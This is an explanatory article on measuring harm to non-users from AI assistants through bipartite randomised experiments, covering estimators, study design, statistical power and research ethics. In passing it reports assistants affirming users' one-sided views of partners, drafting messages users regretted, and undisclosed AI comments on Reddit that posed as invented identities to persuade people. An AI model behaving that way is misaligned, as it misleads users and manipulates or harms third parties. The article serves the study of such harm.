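# Estimating harm to third parties when an AI intervention is randomised over users

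## The problem: some people are randomised and others are harmed

Companies that provide AI assistants use A/B tests to evaluate changes. They give a new model or safeguard to a random subset of users and compare them with the remaining users. This works well for measuring how a change affects users, but some of the harm an assistant contributes to falls on people who never use it. Statisticians call an experiment bipartite when it randomises one set of units and measures outcomes in another. Estimating an effect from a bipartite experiment takes more care than estimating one from an ordinary experiment.

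Suppose a provider has an assistant that drafts and sends messages, and a small number of users have it write threats and insults to, say, a former partner or a local councillor. The provider builds a safeguard that blocks abusive drafts and switches it on for a random half of its users. The provider hopes to protect the recipients, but they have no account, so it cannot switch the safeguard on or off for them. Each recipient may also hear from several users, some with the safeguard and some without. The provider wants to know how much less abuse recipients would suffer if it switched the safeguard on for all users.

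*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built on large language models. It defines a "non-user" as a person who does not operate the assistant but becomes involved through information about them, sensing in a shared space, or exposure to the assistant's outputs and actions. The review includes anticipated risks as well as observed ones, so it does not establish how much harm non-users suffer. Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026) reports that James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning, sued OpenAI in November 2026, claiming that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan his murder. A court has to decide what happened to one person, but an experiment estimates an average over many people, so it cannot show whether the safeguard would have spared any particular person.

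### Potential outcomes and interference

Researchers usually describe such questions in terms developed by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) sets out the simplest form, in which each person i has two potential outcomes: Y_i(1), what would happen with the treatment, and Y_i(0), what would happen without it. The effect on i is the difference between the two, but nobody ever observes both.

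Randomisation avoids this problem for averages. A coin flip is independent of anyone's potential outcomes, so the treated group is a fair sample of the population, and its average outcome estimates the population average of Y_i(1). The untreated group's average outcome likewise estimates the population average of Y_i(0). The difference between the two group averages estimates the average treatment effect.

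Writing only Y_i(1) and Y_i(0) assumes that i's outcome depends on i's own treatment and nobody else's. This is the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). When one person's treatment affects another's outcome, there is interference. Vaccination is the standard example, since a vaccinated person is less likely to infect the people around them. In the message case the assumption fails in a more basic way, because recipients have no treatment of their own and the safeguard can affect them only through other people.

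### The graph and the deployment-wide effect

The provider randomises access for m users and wants to measure harm to n third parties. A bipartite graph links each user to the third parties that user can affect, and has no links within either group. A third party's degree, d, is the number of users linked to them. A user's reach is the number of third parties linked to that user.

An assignment of the safeguard is a list of m entries, 1 for each user who has it and 0 for each user who does not. In principle, a third party's harm could differ under every possible list, so each third party has 2^m potential outcomes. With 20 users, that is 1,048,576 potential outcomes, and the experiment reveals only one of them.

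*Design-based causal inference in bipartite experiments* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the graph to reduce this number. In a talk on the paper, co-author Ding (2025) says that 2^m outcomes are "too many to make progress" and gives the simplifying assumption that a third party's outcome depends only on the treatments of the users linked to them. A third party linked to d users then has 2^d potential outcomes, so a recipient who hears from three users has eight, regardless of how many users the provider has.

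The assumption allows the treatments of linked users to combine in any way. Two senders may encourage each other, or one may write more when the other stops. But the graph must contain every route by which harm can spread. If one recipient forwards an abusive message to another, the second recipient's harm also depends on the first recipient's senders, so the graph must link those senders to the second recipient.

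The deployment-wide effect, written τ, compares two of the potential outcomes of each third party and averages the difference:

τ = (1/n) Σ_i [Y_i(all treated) − Y_i(none treated)]

When Y measures harm, a negative τ means that the safeguard protects people. τ is also known as the total treatment effect or the global average treatment effect. Kurennoy (2026), in *EARL*, describes it as the quantity relevant to a launch decision, because it captures the effect of a full rollout. A provider with a narrower plan, such as switching the safeguard on only for new accounts, would instead need to compare the two assignments it is choosing between.

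An invented example with three users (A, B and C) and four recipients illustrates the definition. The last three columns give the number of abusive messages each recipient would get in a month.

| Recipient | Linked users | Degree | No user has the safeguard | All users have it | Only A has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 3 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
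| 4 | C | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Mean | | | 6 | 2 | 4.5 |

Here τ is 2 − 6 = −4 messages per recipient per month. If the coin flips give the safeguard to A alone, the provider sees only the last column. In that column, recipient 1 has the same value as under full deployment, and recipient 4 has the same value as under no deployment. Recipients 2 and 3 each have a value that differs from both their full-deployment value and their no-deployment value.

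### From power plants to marketplaces

The formal treatment of this problem began with air pollution. In *Bipartite Causal Inference with Interference* (2018; journal version 2021), Zigler and Papadogeorgou asked how hospital admissions for cardiovascular disease change when power plants install equipment that cuts their nitrogen oxide emissions. The equipment is installed at plants, of which there were 473, but admissions are measured in zip codes, of which there were 23,458. The wind carries pollution from many plants to one place and from one plant to many places, while one patient's admission does not raise another patient's risk. The interference therefore comes from shared exposure, as it does when several recipients hear from the same abusive user. Zigler and Papadogeorgou called the assumption that only the plants upwind of a zip code affect its admissions "structured SUTVA".

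Their study differs from the provider's experiment in two ways. No one randomised the plants, so the analysis had to adjust for differences between plants that installed the equipment and plants that did not. They also estimated direct and indirect effects rather than τ. The direct effect is the effect on a zip code of treating one particular plant while the other upwind plants follow a fixed pattern of treatment. The indirect effect is the effect of changing that pattern while the one plant's treatment stays the same. Both require the analyst to decide which plant counts as a zip code's own, such as the closest upwind plant or the largest, because nothing in the setting determines the choice.

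Online marketplaces then took up the design for randomised experiments. Doudchenko, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Causal inference with bipartite designs*, explain why it suits a site such as Amazon or Airbnb. If the site gives discounts to random buyers, two people may see different offers for the same item and feel cheated. If it discounts random items and compares how items sell, the comparison can be distorted because discounted items can take sales from undiscounted substitutes. So the site randomises items and measures buyers, each of whom looks at many items. The safeguard experiment has the same structure, but buyers are the site's own customers and it can see what they do, whereas the recipients of messages are strangers to the provider.

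Ding points out that two familiar designs are special cases. If the people randomised are the same as the people measured, and each has a link only to themselves, τ is the ordinary average treatment effect. If each outcome unit has exactly one link, the design is a cluster-randomised trial, such as a study that randomises classrooms and tests the pupils, where each pupil is either treated or untreated. The new difficulty therefore starts when an outcome unit has two or more links. Recipients who hear from only one user form a cluster trial inside the larger experiment, so the provider could compare them directly, but it would learn nothing about people whom several users target, who may well be the worst off.

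### Comparisons that miss the effect

The easiest comparison is between users with the safeguard and users without it. The provider might find that users with the safeguard send fewer abusive messages and complain more about refusals. Those are effects on users. The number of abusive messages sent also approximates the harm to recipients, provided that harm rises in step with the number of messages, that no user's sending depends on another user's treatment, and that blocked users do not go elsewhere. The last condition is the doubtful one, because a user who is refused may type the threat into an ordinary email instead, and the provider would still record the refusal as a success.

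When users' outcomes do depend on one another, the comparison has a further limit. Owusu and Avila Márquez (2026), in *Causal Identification under Interference*, show that under any form of interference, the standard formulas for comparing treated with untreated people recover an average direct effect plus a bias. The average direct effect is the effect of changing one person's own treatment while everyone else's treatments vary according to the assignment mechanism. The bias disappears when a person's own assignment carries no information about other people's, which independent coin flips guarantee. Even then, the comparison estimates only the effect of a person's own treatment on that person.

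The direct effect can be far from the effect of treating everyone. Owusu and Avila Márquez give the example of temporary-agency workers in Italy, who plausibly competed with other job seekers for the same local vacancies. For a simpler example, suppose a hundred applicants compete for ten interviews, and an AI assistant improves applicants' letters. In an experiment, applicants with the assistant win more interviews than those without it, so the direct effect is positive. If all hundred have the assistant, there are still only ten interviews, so full deployment has no effect on the share of applicants who get one.

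The analyst might instead sort the recipients into a treated arm and an untreated arm. Doudchenko and colleagues note that outcome units have no treatment label in a bipartite experiment, and the labels an analyst might invent can mislead. One option is to label each recipient by the assignment of a single user, such as the one who has known them longest. If ten users write to each recipient and each adds the same amount of harm, the comparison recovers on average a tenth of τ, because that user accounts for only a tenth of the effect. Another option is to count a recipient as treated if at least one linked user has the safeguard. If a fair coin assigns the safeguard, a recipient with one linked user counts as treated half the time, and a recipient with five counts as treated 31 times in 32. The treated arm therefore over-represents people who receive abuse from many senders, and a safeguard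 that works can look harmful.

Each third party has an exposure, which is the share of their linked users who are treated, possibly weighted by how much each user matters to them. We observe an outcome that enters τ only for third parties whose exposure is exactly one or zero. Inverse-probability weighting can estimate τ from those third parties alone, but when third parties are linked to many users, hardly any have an exposure of one or zero, and the analyst needs stronger assumptions.

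### Harm compared with what

The "none treated" condition needs to be defined as carefully as the "all treated" condition. Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what people would have done otherwise, and that the choice of comparison can change even the sign of the effect. In one of the paper's examples, Therabot, a chatbot for mental health treatment, improved patients' symptoms in a four-week trial, but the control group was on a waiting list, and waiting may itself make symptoms worse. In another example, from experiments on loneliness, fifteen minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as talking to an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube produced no such reduction.

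Tappin is writing about effects on users, but the point also applies to third parties. Suppose recipients would get an average of five abusive messages a month if the assistant did not exist and people wrote their own, eight with the current assistant and no safeguard, seven with an older model, and six with the current assistant and the safeguard. The safeguarded assistant then has an effect of −2 compared with the current assistant without the safeguard, −1 compared with the older model, and +1 compared with no assistant. Each is a correct value of τ for its own control condition, so a provider could truthfully publish whichever it preferred.

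A trial that switches a safeguard on and off provides no information about what would happen without the assistant. The provider could randomise access to the assistant instead, but some users who lose access may switch to a competitor's product, so the control group would lack this provider's assistant but not necessarily every assistant. Regulation can also leave the comparison unspecified. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and Tappin finds no explanation of what "otherwise" means in the Act or its guidelines.

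### Fixed outcomes and random assignment

There are two accounts of where the error in an estimate of τ comes from. Design-based inference treats the potential outcomes as fixed numbers, like those in the table above, and only the assignment as random. With three users and a fair coin, there are eight equally likely assignments. Each reveals a different part of the potential outcomes and gives one value of the estimator. The estimator is unbiased if those eight values average to τ, and its variance is their mean squared distance from their own average. The only probabilities involved are those of the assignments, which the provider knows exactly because it ran the randomisation, so this approach doesn't require a theory of how abuse arises.

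Model-based inference starts from an equation for the outcome. The analyst might write harm as a constant, plus a slope times exposure, plus a random error, and derive the uncertainty from the assumed behaviour of the error. This can be much more precise, because recipients with mixed exposure also contribute. But it depends on the equation being right, and a straight line is a questionable description of harassment, because a recipient with three stalkers may be nearly as frightened as before if one of them keeps writing. The analyst also has to allow for correlated errors, since recipients who hear from the same users will tend to have related outcomes.

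*Design-based inference for generalized network experiments with stochastic interventions* (Chattopadhyay, Imai and Zubizarreta, 2023) describes the design-based approach as a dominant approach for randomised experiments with interference. Researchers were late to apply it to bipartite experiments. Lu and colleagues object that existing bipartite methods often rely on strong outcome models, which they replace with conditions on how sparse the graph is. Analysts can also combine outcome modelling with the design-based approach by assuming a particular shape for the response to exposure while treating the assignment as the only source of chance.

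If we treat potential outcomes as fixed, our conclusions apply only to the n third parties in the graph during the weeks the experiment ran. Bhadra and Schweinberger suggest treating potential outcomes as random when the aim is to generalise to other populations, which requires assumptions about how those outcomes came about. The amount of information also depends more on how many users the provider randomised than on how many people it measured. For example, if ten users write to a million recipients between them, the provider can measure a million outcomes but has made only ten random assignments.

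## Recording third parties, their links to users and the harm they suffer

The example with three users and four recipients came with its numbers filled in. A real provider has to assemble that table from its own logs, other companies' records and sometimes the third parties themselves. It needs a list of the people it will count, a record of which users can affect each of them, and a measure of what they suffered. Some possible trials, with a source for each record:

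| Users in the trial | Third parties | Links | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who send messages | Recipients | Messages from the previous 90 days | Survey answers, blocks, abuse reports |
| Peer reviewers | Authors of submitted papers | The conference's reviewer assignments | Successful appeals, outside ratings of the reviews |
| Programmers | Maintainers of open-source projects | Earlier code contributions | Hours lost to faulty code |
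| Sellers | Buyers | Past purchases | Refunds, complaints about false descriptions |

### A list that predates the trial

The provider should list the n third parties before it assigns the safeguard, and keep all of them in the analysis whatever happens later. The safeguard can affect whom users contact, so a list of everyone they contacted during the trial, though easier to pull from the logs, would depend partly on the safeguard's effects.

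Suppose the list has 1,000 people. Without the safeguard, users message all of them and threaten 100. With the safeguard, many casual users lose interest, and only 400 people are messaged and 60 threatened. The share of contacted people who receive a threat rises from 10% to 15%, while the share of everyone on the list who receives one falls from 10% to 6%. An analyst who looked only at the people contacted would conclude that the safeguard did damage, even though 40 fewer people were threatened. Counting only people who complained is even worse, because nearly everyone in the data would have suffered harm with or without the safeguard.

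A list of past contacts leaves out strangers whom users first target during the trial, so τ describes only people whom users already knew. Zigler and Papadogeorgou avoided this in their power-plant study by counting admissions in each zip code, which included patients whom nobody had named in advance. A provider could list schools or online forums and count incidents in each. The drawback is that a large school has contact with many users, which gives it a very high degree.

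### Links from earlier contact

Analysts can't directly observe which users can affect which third parties, so they use past contact as a proxy. *Design and Analysis of Bipartite Experiments under a Linear Exposure-Response Model* (Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues, 2021) uses 83 million Amazon reviews to simulate a trial that changes the pricing of items and measures customer satisfaction. It links each customer to every item they had reviewed and gives all of a customer's links equal weight, so someone who had reviewed 200 items, 90 of them treated, has an exposure of 0.45. A provider studying messages might instead weight each link by the user's share of the messages the recipient received, so a user who sent 30 of a recipient's 40 messages would have a weight of 0.75.

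Reviews are a convenient but incomplete record of purchases, since people buy many things they never review. Harshaw and colleagues also dropped customers with fewer than 100 reviews to keep the computation manageable. That rule uses only past behaviour, so it doesn't select customers by their outcomes, but in a real trial it would limit the conclusions to unusually active reviewers.

Links have to come from before the assignment for the same reason as the list. *Experimentation on Endogenous Graphs* (Wang, Bakhitov and Coey, 2024) gives a small example of what goes wrong otherwise, adapted here to messages. Suppose there is one user and one recipient, and the recipient gets five abusive messages a month from somebody outside the trial whatever the user does, so the true effect is zero. A fair coin decides whether the user is treated, the user contacts the recipient only if treated, and the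 analyst draws links from contacts made during the trial. If the user is treated, the recipient appears fully treated, and inverse-probability weighting divides five by the one-half chance of treatment, which gives 10. If the user is not treated, there is no link and the estimate is 0. The estimate therefore averages 5 instead of zero.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that past contact may omit routes that matter during the trial, because people form and drop contacts all the time, with or without a treatment. The provider also has to choose a time window. A short window misses people who write rarely, while a long one includes people who have lost touch. Each unnecessary link makes it less likely that all of a recipient's linked users share one treatment. Suppose a recipient heard from three users in the last 90 days and from six in the last two years. If a separate fair coin flip decides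 each user's treatment, the chance that all the linked users are treated is 1 in 8 with the short window and 1 in 64 with the long one.

A missing link can bias the estimate, whereas an unnecessary one mostly makes it less precise. Wang and colleagues point out that a graph linking everyone to everyone always satisfies the definition, though it would leave the analyst with almost nothing to compare. A reasonable way to choose a window is to test several on older data, by building the graph from one quarter's messages and measuring what share of the next quarter's contacts it contains.

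Providers also differ in how much contact they can see. A conference has a full record of which reviewers have which papers. If an assistant sends email on a user's behalf, its provider has the recipient's address, but if it only drafts text, the provider may not know where the text goes after the user copies it. If one recipient appears under two addresses, the analyst will count one person linked to two users as two people linked to one user each. Shi, Karrer and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Analysis of Bipartite Experiments*, present methods they used at Meta. They assume a known graph throughout, and say at the end that analysts rarely know the true one in full.

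### Measuring what happened to people

The easiest measures to obtain are complaints and takedown requests, which are demands that a site remove material. For either to be made, the victim must notice the harm, know where to report it and think reporting is worth the effort. Platforms' own records, such as blocks or removals by moderators, depend less on the victim. They can still mislead if a safeguard changes the wording of abuse so that a platform's filters are less likely to detect it. Surveys can reach people who never complained, but some will not answer, possibly including those who suffered most.

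Complaints are an especially risky measure of harm when the intervention also affects the share of harmed people who complain. Suppose that under no deployment 10 people per thousand suffer harm and 20% of them report it. Under full deployment 8 per thousand suffer harm, but 30% of them report it, perhaps because the new version adds a notice telling recipients how to complain. Reports then rise by a fifth, from 2.0 to 2.4 per thousand, even though harm has fallen by a fifth.

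The general relation is

reports = harm × share reported,

assuming that every report is genuine. In this example, an increase in the share reported from 20% to 25% would be enough to hide the improvement completely. Nor does a rough idea of the reporting rate help much. If the provider knows only that the rate lies somewhere between 20% and 30% in each condition, then 2.0 reports imply between 6.7 and 10 people harmed, and 2.4 reports imply between 8 and 12. The effect could be anything from a fall of 2 per thousand to a rise of 5.3.

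The provider can narrow this range by surveying a random sample from the list, including people who never complained, and asking those who were harmed whether they reported it. A survey of 20,000 people in the no-deployment condition would find about 200 who had been harmed, which is enough to estimate a reporting rate of 20% to within about six percentage points. The provider can then estimate the harm in each condition by dividing the number of reports by that condition's estimated reporting rate. If the harm affects only one person in 10,000, however, the same survey would find about two victims, too few to estimate a reporting rate.

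### What conversation logs contain

Providers already hold detailed records of what users ask for. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. At the time, Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. One model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the risk in the rest from none to severe. The researchers then studied summaries of groups of similar conversations to avoid reading users' raw chats.

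Third parties appear often in these summaries. When the assistant risked distorting a user's view of reality, it was most often about what a third party thought or felt. The assistant called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account, and wrote complete messages that users appeared to send unchanged. One summary covers about 50 cases in which users sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them on, and often regretted it immediately. Some of these users said the other person then blocked or rejected them.

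Sharma and colleagues mainly measured potential for harm. They found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, and found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.016% to 0.021%). They regard such figures as probable lower bounds, because a user who regrets a message may never come back to say so.

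The gap is wider for recipients, because all the information about them comes from the user who wrote to them. If a user is delighted with a message that terrifies a former partner, the log records only the user's satisfaction. The screening step also excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, since Sharma and colleagues were studying harm to users' own autonomy and did not think an assistant should empower such people. A provider testing a safeguard against abuse would be most interested in those conversations. The narrow confidence intervals also cover only sampling error. The rating model came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that allows many disagreements between moderate and severe.

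In a randomised trial, researchers can use logs to test whether the safeguard changes what users write with the assistant, but they need another source for information about the recipients.

### How many people a rare harm requires

One victim in 10,000 is not an extreme assumption for serious harm. The signs of regretted or misguided action that Sharma and colleagues found came to 1.8 per 10,000, although they counted conversations and not recipients. Suppose a safeguard reduces a harm from 1 in 10,000 third parties to 0.8 in 10,000. The provider wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of declaring an effect when there is none. For a simple comparison of two independent groups, the standard formula for the number in each is

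(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the two rates of harm, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen error level and power. Here that is 7.85 × 0.00018 / 0.00002², or about 3.5 million people per arm. In groups of that size, about 353 people would suffer harm without the safeguard and 283 with it. The difference is 70, while chance alone moves it by about 25 in a typical trial, so the signal is a little under three times the noise.

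That calculation assumes that every third party falls in one arm or the other. If each has three linked users and a fair coin treats half of all users, only one third party in eight has three treated users, and one in eight has none. The remaining three-quarters have a mixture. The provider therefore needs about 28 million third parties to get 3.5 million in each arm. The requirement doubles with every additional link:

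| Degree | Share of third parties in each arm | Needed to detect 1 → 0.8 in 10,000 | Needed to detect 1 → 0.8 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 7 million | 70,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 14 million | 140,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 28 million | 280,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 113 million | 1.1 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 3.6 billion | 36 million |

If each third party has 3 links to users, 28 million third parties have about 85 million links. If each user reaches 20 people, the trial needs a little over 4 million users, which only the largest providers could enrol. These numbers are too low because they treat third parties as independent. Two recipients who hear from the same user tend to end up in the same arm, so they contribute less information than two with no user in common.

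Under-reporting further increases the number of people the trial needs. If victims report only a fifth of the harm, at the same rate in both arms, the provider must detect a fall from 0.2 to 0.16 in 10,000, which requires five times as many people.

Based on the last column of the table, one possible solution is to measure a more common outcome. Insulting messages are far more frequent than credible threats, so a trial of realistic size might detect a change in them. The provider would then have to argue that threats fall along with insults, but a safeguard that blocks crude language might well reduce insults without affecting calm, deliberate threats.

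Measuring the outcome before the trial can also make the estimate more precise. Shi and colleagues analysed an experiment that randomised Facebook Groups and measured the groups' members. Adjusting for each member's earlier value of the same measure narrowed the confidence intervals by 60% to 90% across six measures. Without the adjustment, narrowing an interval by 90% would require a sample 100 times as large. But the gain depends on how well earlier values predict later ones, and most victims of a rare harm have no history of it. The adjustment reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the main estimate and the same calculation on earlier data, so a correlation of 0.3 would narrow the interval by less than 5%.

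### Privacy and consent

A table of links is sensitive even without any message text. It could show that a particular woman still hears from a former husband, or which reviewer has which paper. Recipients, unlike users, have not accepted the provider's terms. The analysis requires only a code for each person, the pairs of codes that are linked, and an outcome. A messaging platform could do the matching and give the provider a table without names, although someone who knew some of a person's contacts might still recognise them from the pattern of links.

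Protecting privacy conflicts with measuring harm here. Sharma and colleagues examined only single conversations because of privacy restrictions. This protected users and the people they discussed, but it also meant the researchers could not follow a user from one conversation to the next, let alone follow a message to its recipient.

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) draws on medical challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a pathogen. The standards for these studies require researchers to keep the infection from spreading to outsiders and to tell volunteers about that risk. In a bipartite experiment, the outsiders are the people whose harm the researchers measure, so a user's consent cannot replace theirs.

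Asking 28 million people individually for consent is hardly possible, so a provider would probably seek a waiver. Sen and colleagues list the US federal conditions for a review board to grant one. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm people's rights and welfare, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and people should receive further information afterwards where appropriate. A trial of a new safeguard can reasonably be said to meet the condition on risk if the control group keeps the current assistant, because no recipient is worse off than before. This argument is weaker if the provider withholds the safeguard despite already having good evidence that it works. A trial that gives half the users a more permissive assistant would be much harder to defend, because it would expose recipients to a new risk.

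Researchers have run experiments on outsiders without asking them. Sen and colleagues describe how a team at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to study how well the maintainers reviewed it. A more recent case, closer to AI assistants, took place on Reddit.

### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted comments there without disclosing that AI had written them. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments, from 33 accounts, that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. For some comments, another model had first inferred the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics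 from earlier posts. About 43% of the comments claimed an identity or experience in the first person. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, after finishing it, and the moderators told the forum in April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the importance of the subject justified it. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that people in this forum had asked to hear opposing arguments. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that they also said an unaware audience was necessary to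 imitate how people would meet a real manipulator, that a team member had checked every comment, and that none advocated a harmful position. The university called the project's insights important and its risks "minimal".

Critics rejected the claim that the risks were low. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, wrote on Bluesky that deceiving people without their consent is not low risk, and that the forum's reaction was itself evidence of harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the study had damaged the forum because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. The claim that the content was harmless is also questionable. The Atlantic found a comment arguing that a conspiracy theory about the September 11 attacks had some merit, and Jaidka and Ahmed note that the models had instructions not to prioritise ethical considerations.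 Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be at the upper end of human persuasiveness.

The experiment measured success by "deltas", the points that forum members award to a comment that changes their mind. Deltas do not measure distress or lost trust, so they could not settle the dispute about harm.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but this advice was not binding. The principal investigator later received a formal warning. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee now plans stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities, and the researchers decided not to publish.

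Much online research goes ahead without any ethics review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned a review board or anything similar. But the moderators drew the line between observing members and manipulating them, and a safeguard trial is hard to place on either side, because the provider only observes the recipients but does so after changing how other people treat them.

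The researchers' argument for secrecy is much weaker for a safeguard trial, because recipients can know that a trial is running without knowing which senders have the safeguard. If the provider gives everyone on the list the same notice before it assigns the safeguard, reporting may increase, but there is no obvious reason for the increase to depend on people's level of exposure. People who object can leave the list at that stage. The estimate then covers fewer people, but the comparison among those who remain is still fair, which it might not be if people left after the trial had begun to affect them. For harms concentrated in particular forums, a provider could also ask the moderators first. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers, especially ones who approach them beforehand.

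## Estimating the effect from third parties whose users all share one treatment

Once the provider has a list of third parties, their links to users and a measure of harm, it can estimate τ. The most direct method uses only third parties whose linked users all have the safeguard or all lack it. Lu, Shi, Fang, Zhang and Ding developed this method for bipartite experiments in their 2025 paper.

### Weighting by the chance of a shared treatment

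Suppose the provider treats each user independently with probability p. For a third party with degree d, the probability that all of their users are treated is p^d, and the probability that none are is (1 − p)^d. The analyst excludes third parties who have both treated and untreated users.

The people who remain tend to have fewer linked users than the people on the full list. If a fair coin decides each user's treatment, the analyst keeps everyone with one linked user, about half of those with two, and only a sixteenth of those with five. A plain average would therefore mostly describe people who hear from a single user. To correct this, the analyst weights each remaining person by one divided by the probability that their linked users would all get the treatment they got. Someone with five linked users has a 1 in 32 chance that all five are treated, so they get a weight of 32 if that happens.

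The idea comes from survey sampling. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, traces it to Hansen and Hurwitz, who suggested in 1943 that a survey should give more weight to the kinds of people it is less likely to reach. Horvitz and Thompson showed in 1952 that weighting each person by the inverse of their probability of being sampled gives an unbiased estimate.

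To write the estimator down, let T_i equal 1 if all of third party i's users are treated and 0 otherwise, and let U_i equal 1 if none of them is treated and 0 otherwise. Let a_i and b_i be the chances of these two events, so a_i is p^d and b_i is (1 − p)^d for a third party with degree d. If Y_i is the harm the provider actually observes, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is

τ̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [T_i Y_i / a_i − U_i Y_i / b_i]

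The proof that it is unbiased takes one line. When T_i is 1, the observed harm is Y_i(all treated), which is a fixed number, so

E[T_i Y_i / a_i] = a_i × Y_i(all treated) / a_i = Y_i(all treated).

The same step with U_i and b_i gives Y_i(none treated), and the average difference between the two is τ. This argument doesn't require third parties to be independent of one another, so shared users make the estimate noisier without biasing it. Ding also mentions an extension to users with different chances of treatment, where a_i is the product of the linked users' probabilities. Every third party must have some chance of having all their linked users treated and some chance of having none treated, so a provider that always gives the safeguard to certain users can't estimate τ for the people those users write to.

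### An example with four users

In this invented example, four users can affect four third parties, and a fair coin decides each user's treatment.

| Third party | Linked users | Harm if no user is treated | Harm if all users are treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1, 2 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 2, 3 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | | 5 | 2.5 |

The safeguard halves everyone's harm, so τ is −2.5. Suppose the coin flips assign users 1 and 2 to the treatment and leave users 3 and 4 untreated. A and B have only treated users, and D has only an untreated one. C has one of each, so the analyst discards it. The weights are 2 for A, 4 for B and 2 for D.

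The estimated mean under full deployment is (2 × 2 + 4 × 3)/4 = 4, and the estimated mean under no deployment is (2 × 2)/4 = 1. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is therefore +3, a large increase in harm, even though the safeguard halves harm.

Most of this error comes from the weights. The treated weights add up to 6, although there are only four third parties, which inflates the treated mean. The untreated weights add up to only 2, which shrinks the untreated mean. Chance also contributes, because the only untreated person is D, who suffers least in any case.

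Across all sixteen possible assignments, the estimates average exactly −2.5, as the proof implies, but they range from −17 to +8.5, and seven are positive. The highest estimate occurs when the coin flips treat everyone, which is when people suffer least. Because a single estimate can so easily have the wrong sign, nobody should act on one without knowing its variance.

### Dividing by the summed weights

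The Hájek estimator corrects for weights that add up to too much or too little. It divides each side by the sum of that side's weights instead of by n:

τ̂ = (Σ_i T_i Y_i / a_i) / (Σ_i T_i / a_i) − (Σ_i U_i Y_i / b_i) / (Σ_i U_i / b_i)

With users 1 and 2 treated, the treated side becomes 16/6 = 2.67 and the untreated side 4/2 = 2. The estimate is +0.67, which still has the wrong sign but is much closer to −2.5. Each side is now a true weighted average, so it can't fall outside the range of the harms it averages. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the treated mean was 4, although neither A nor B had a harm above 3.

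Here are both estimates for six of the sixteen assignments:

| Treated users | Horvitz–Thompson | Hájek |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17 | None |
| 4 | −15.5 | −5.4 |
| 1 | −8 | −4 |
| 1, 2 | +3 | +0.67 |
| 1, 2, 3 | +7 | +1.2 |
| All | +8.5 | None |

*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which ten units all have an outcome of 1. Nine of them each have a one-half chance of entering the data, and the tenth has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If four of the nine appear, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the mean is 0.8. If the tenth appears as well, the estimate rises to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate is 1 in both cases, because the tenth unit's large weight enters both the numerator and the denominator. Chances this small arise easily in a bipartite experiment. If each user is assigned by a separate fair coin flip, a recipient linked to 17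 users has a 1 in 131,072 chance that all of them are treated.

Gao and Ding (2023), in *Causal inference in network experiments*, mention another advantage of the Hájek estimate, which is that it stays the same when a constant is added to every outcome. If everyone in the example suffered ten more units of harm from some outside source, τ would still be −2.5 and the Hájek estimate would still be +0.67, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would rise from +3 to +13. Similarly, if an analyst records who escaped harm instead of who suffered it, the Hájek estimate changes only in sign, whereas the Horvitz–Thompson estimate can also change in size.

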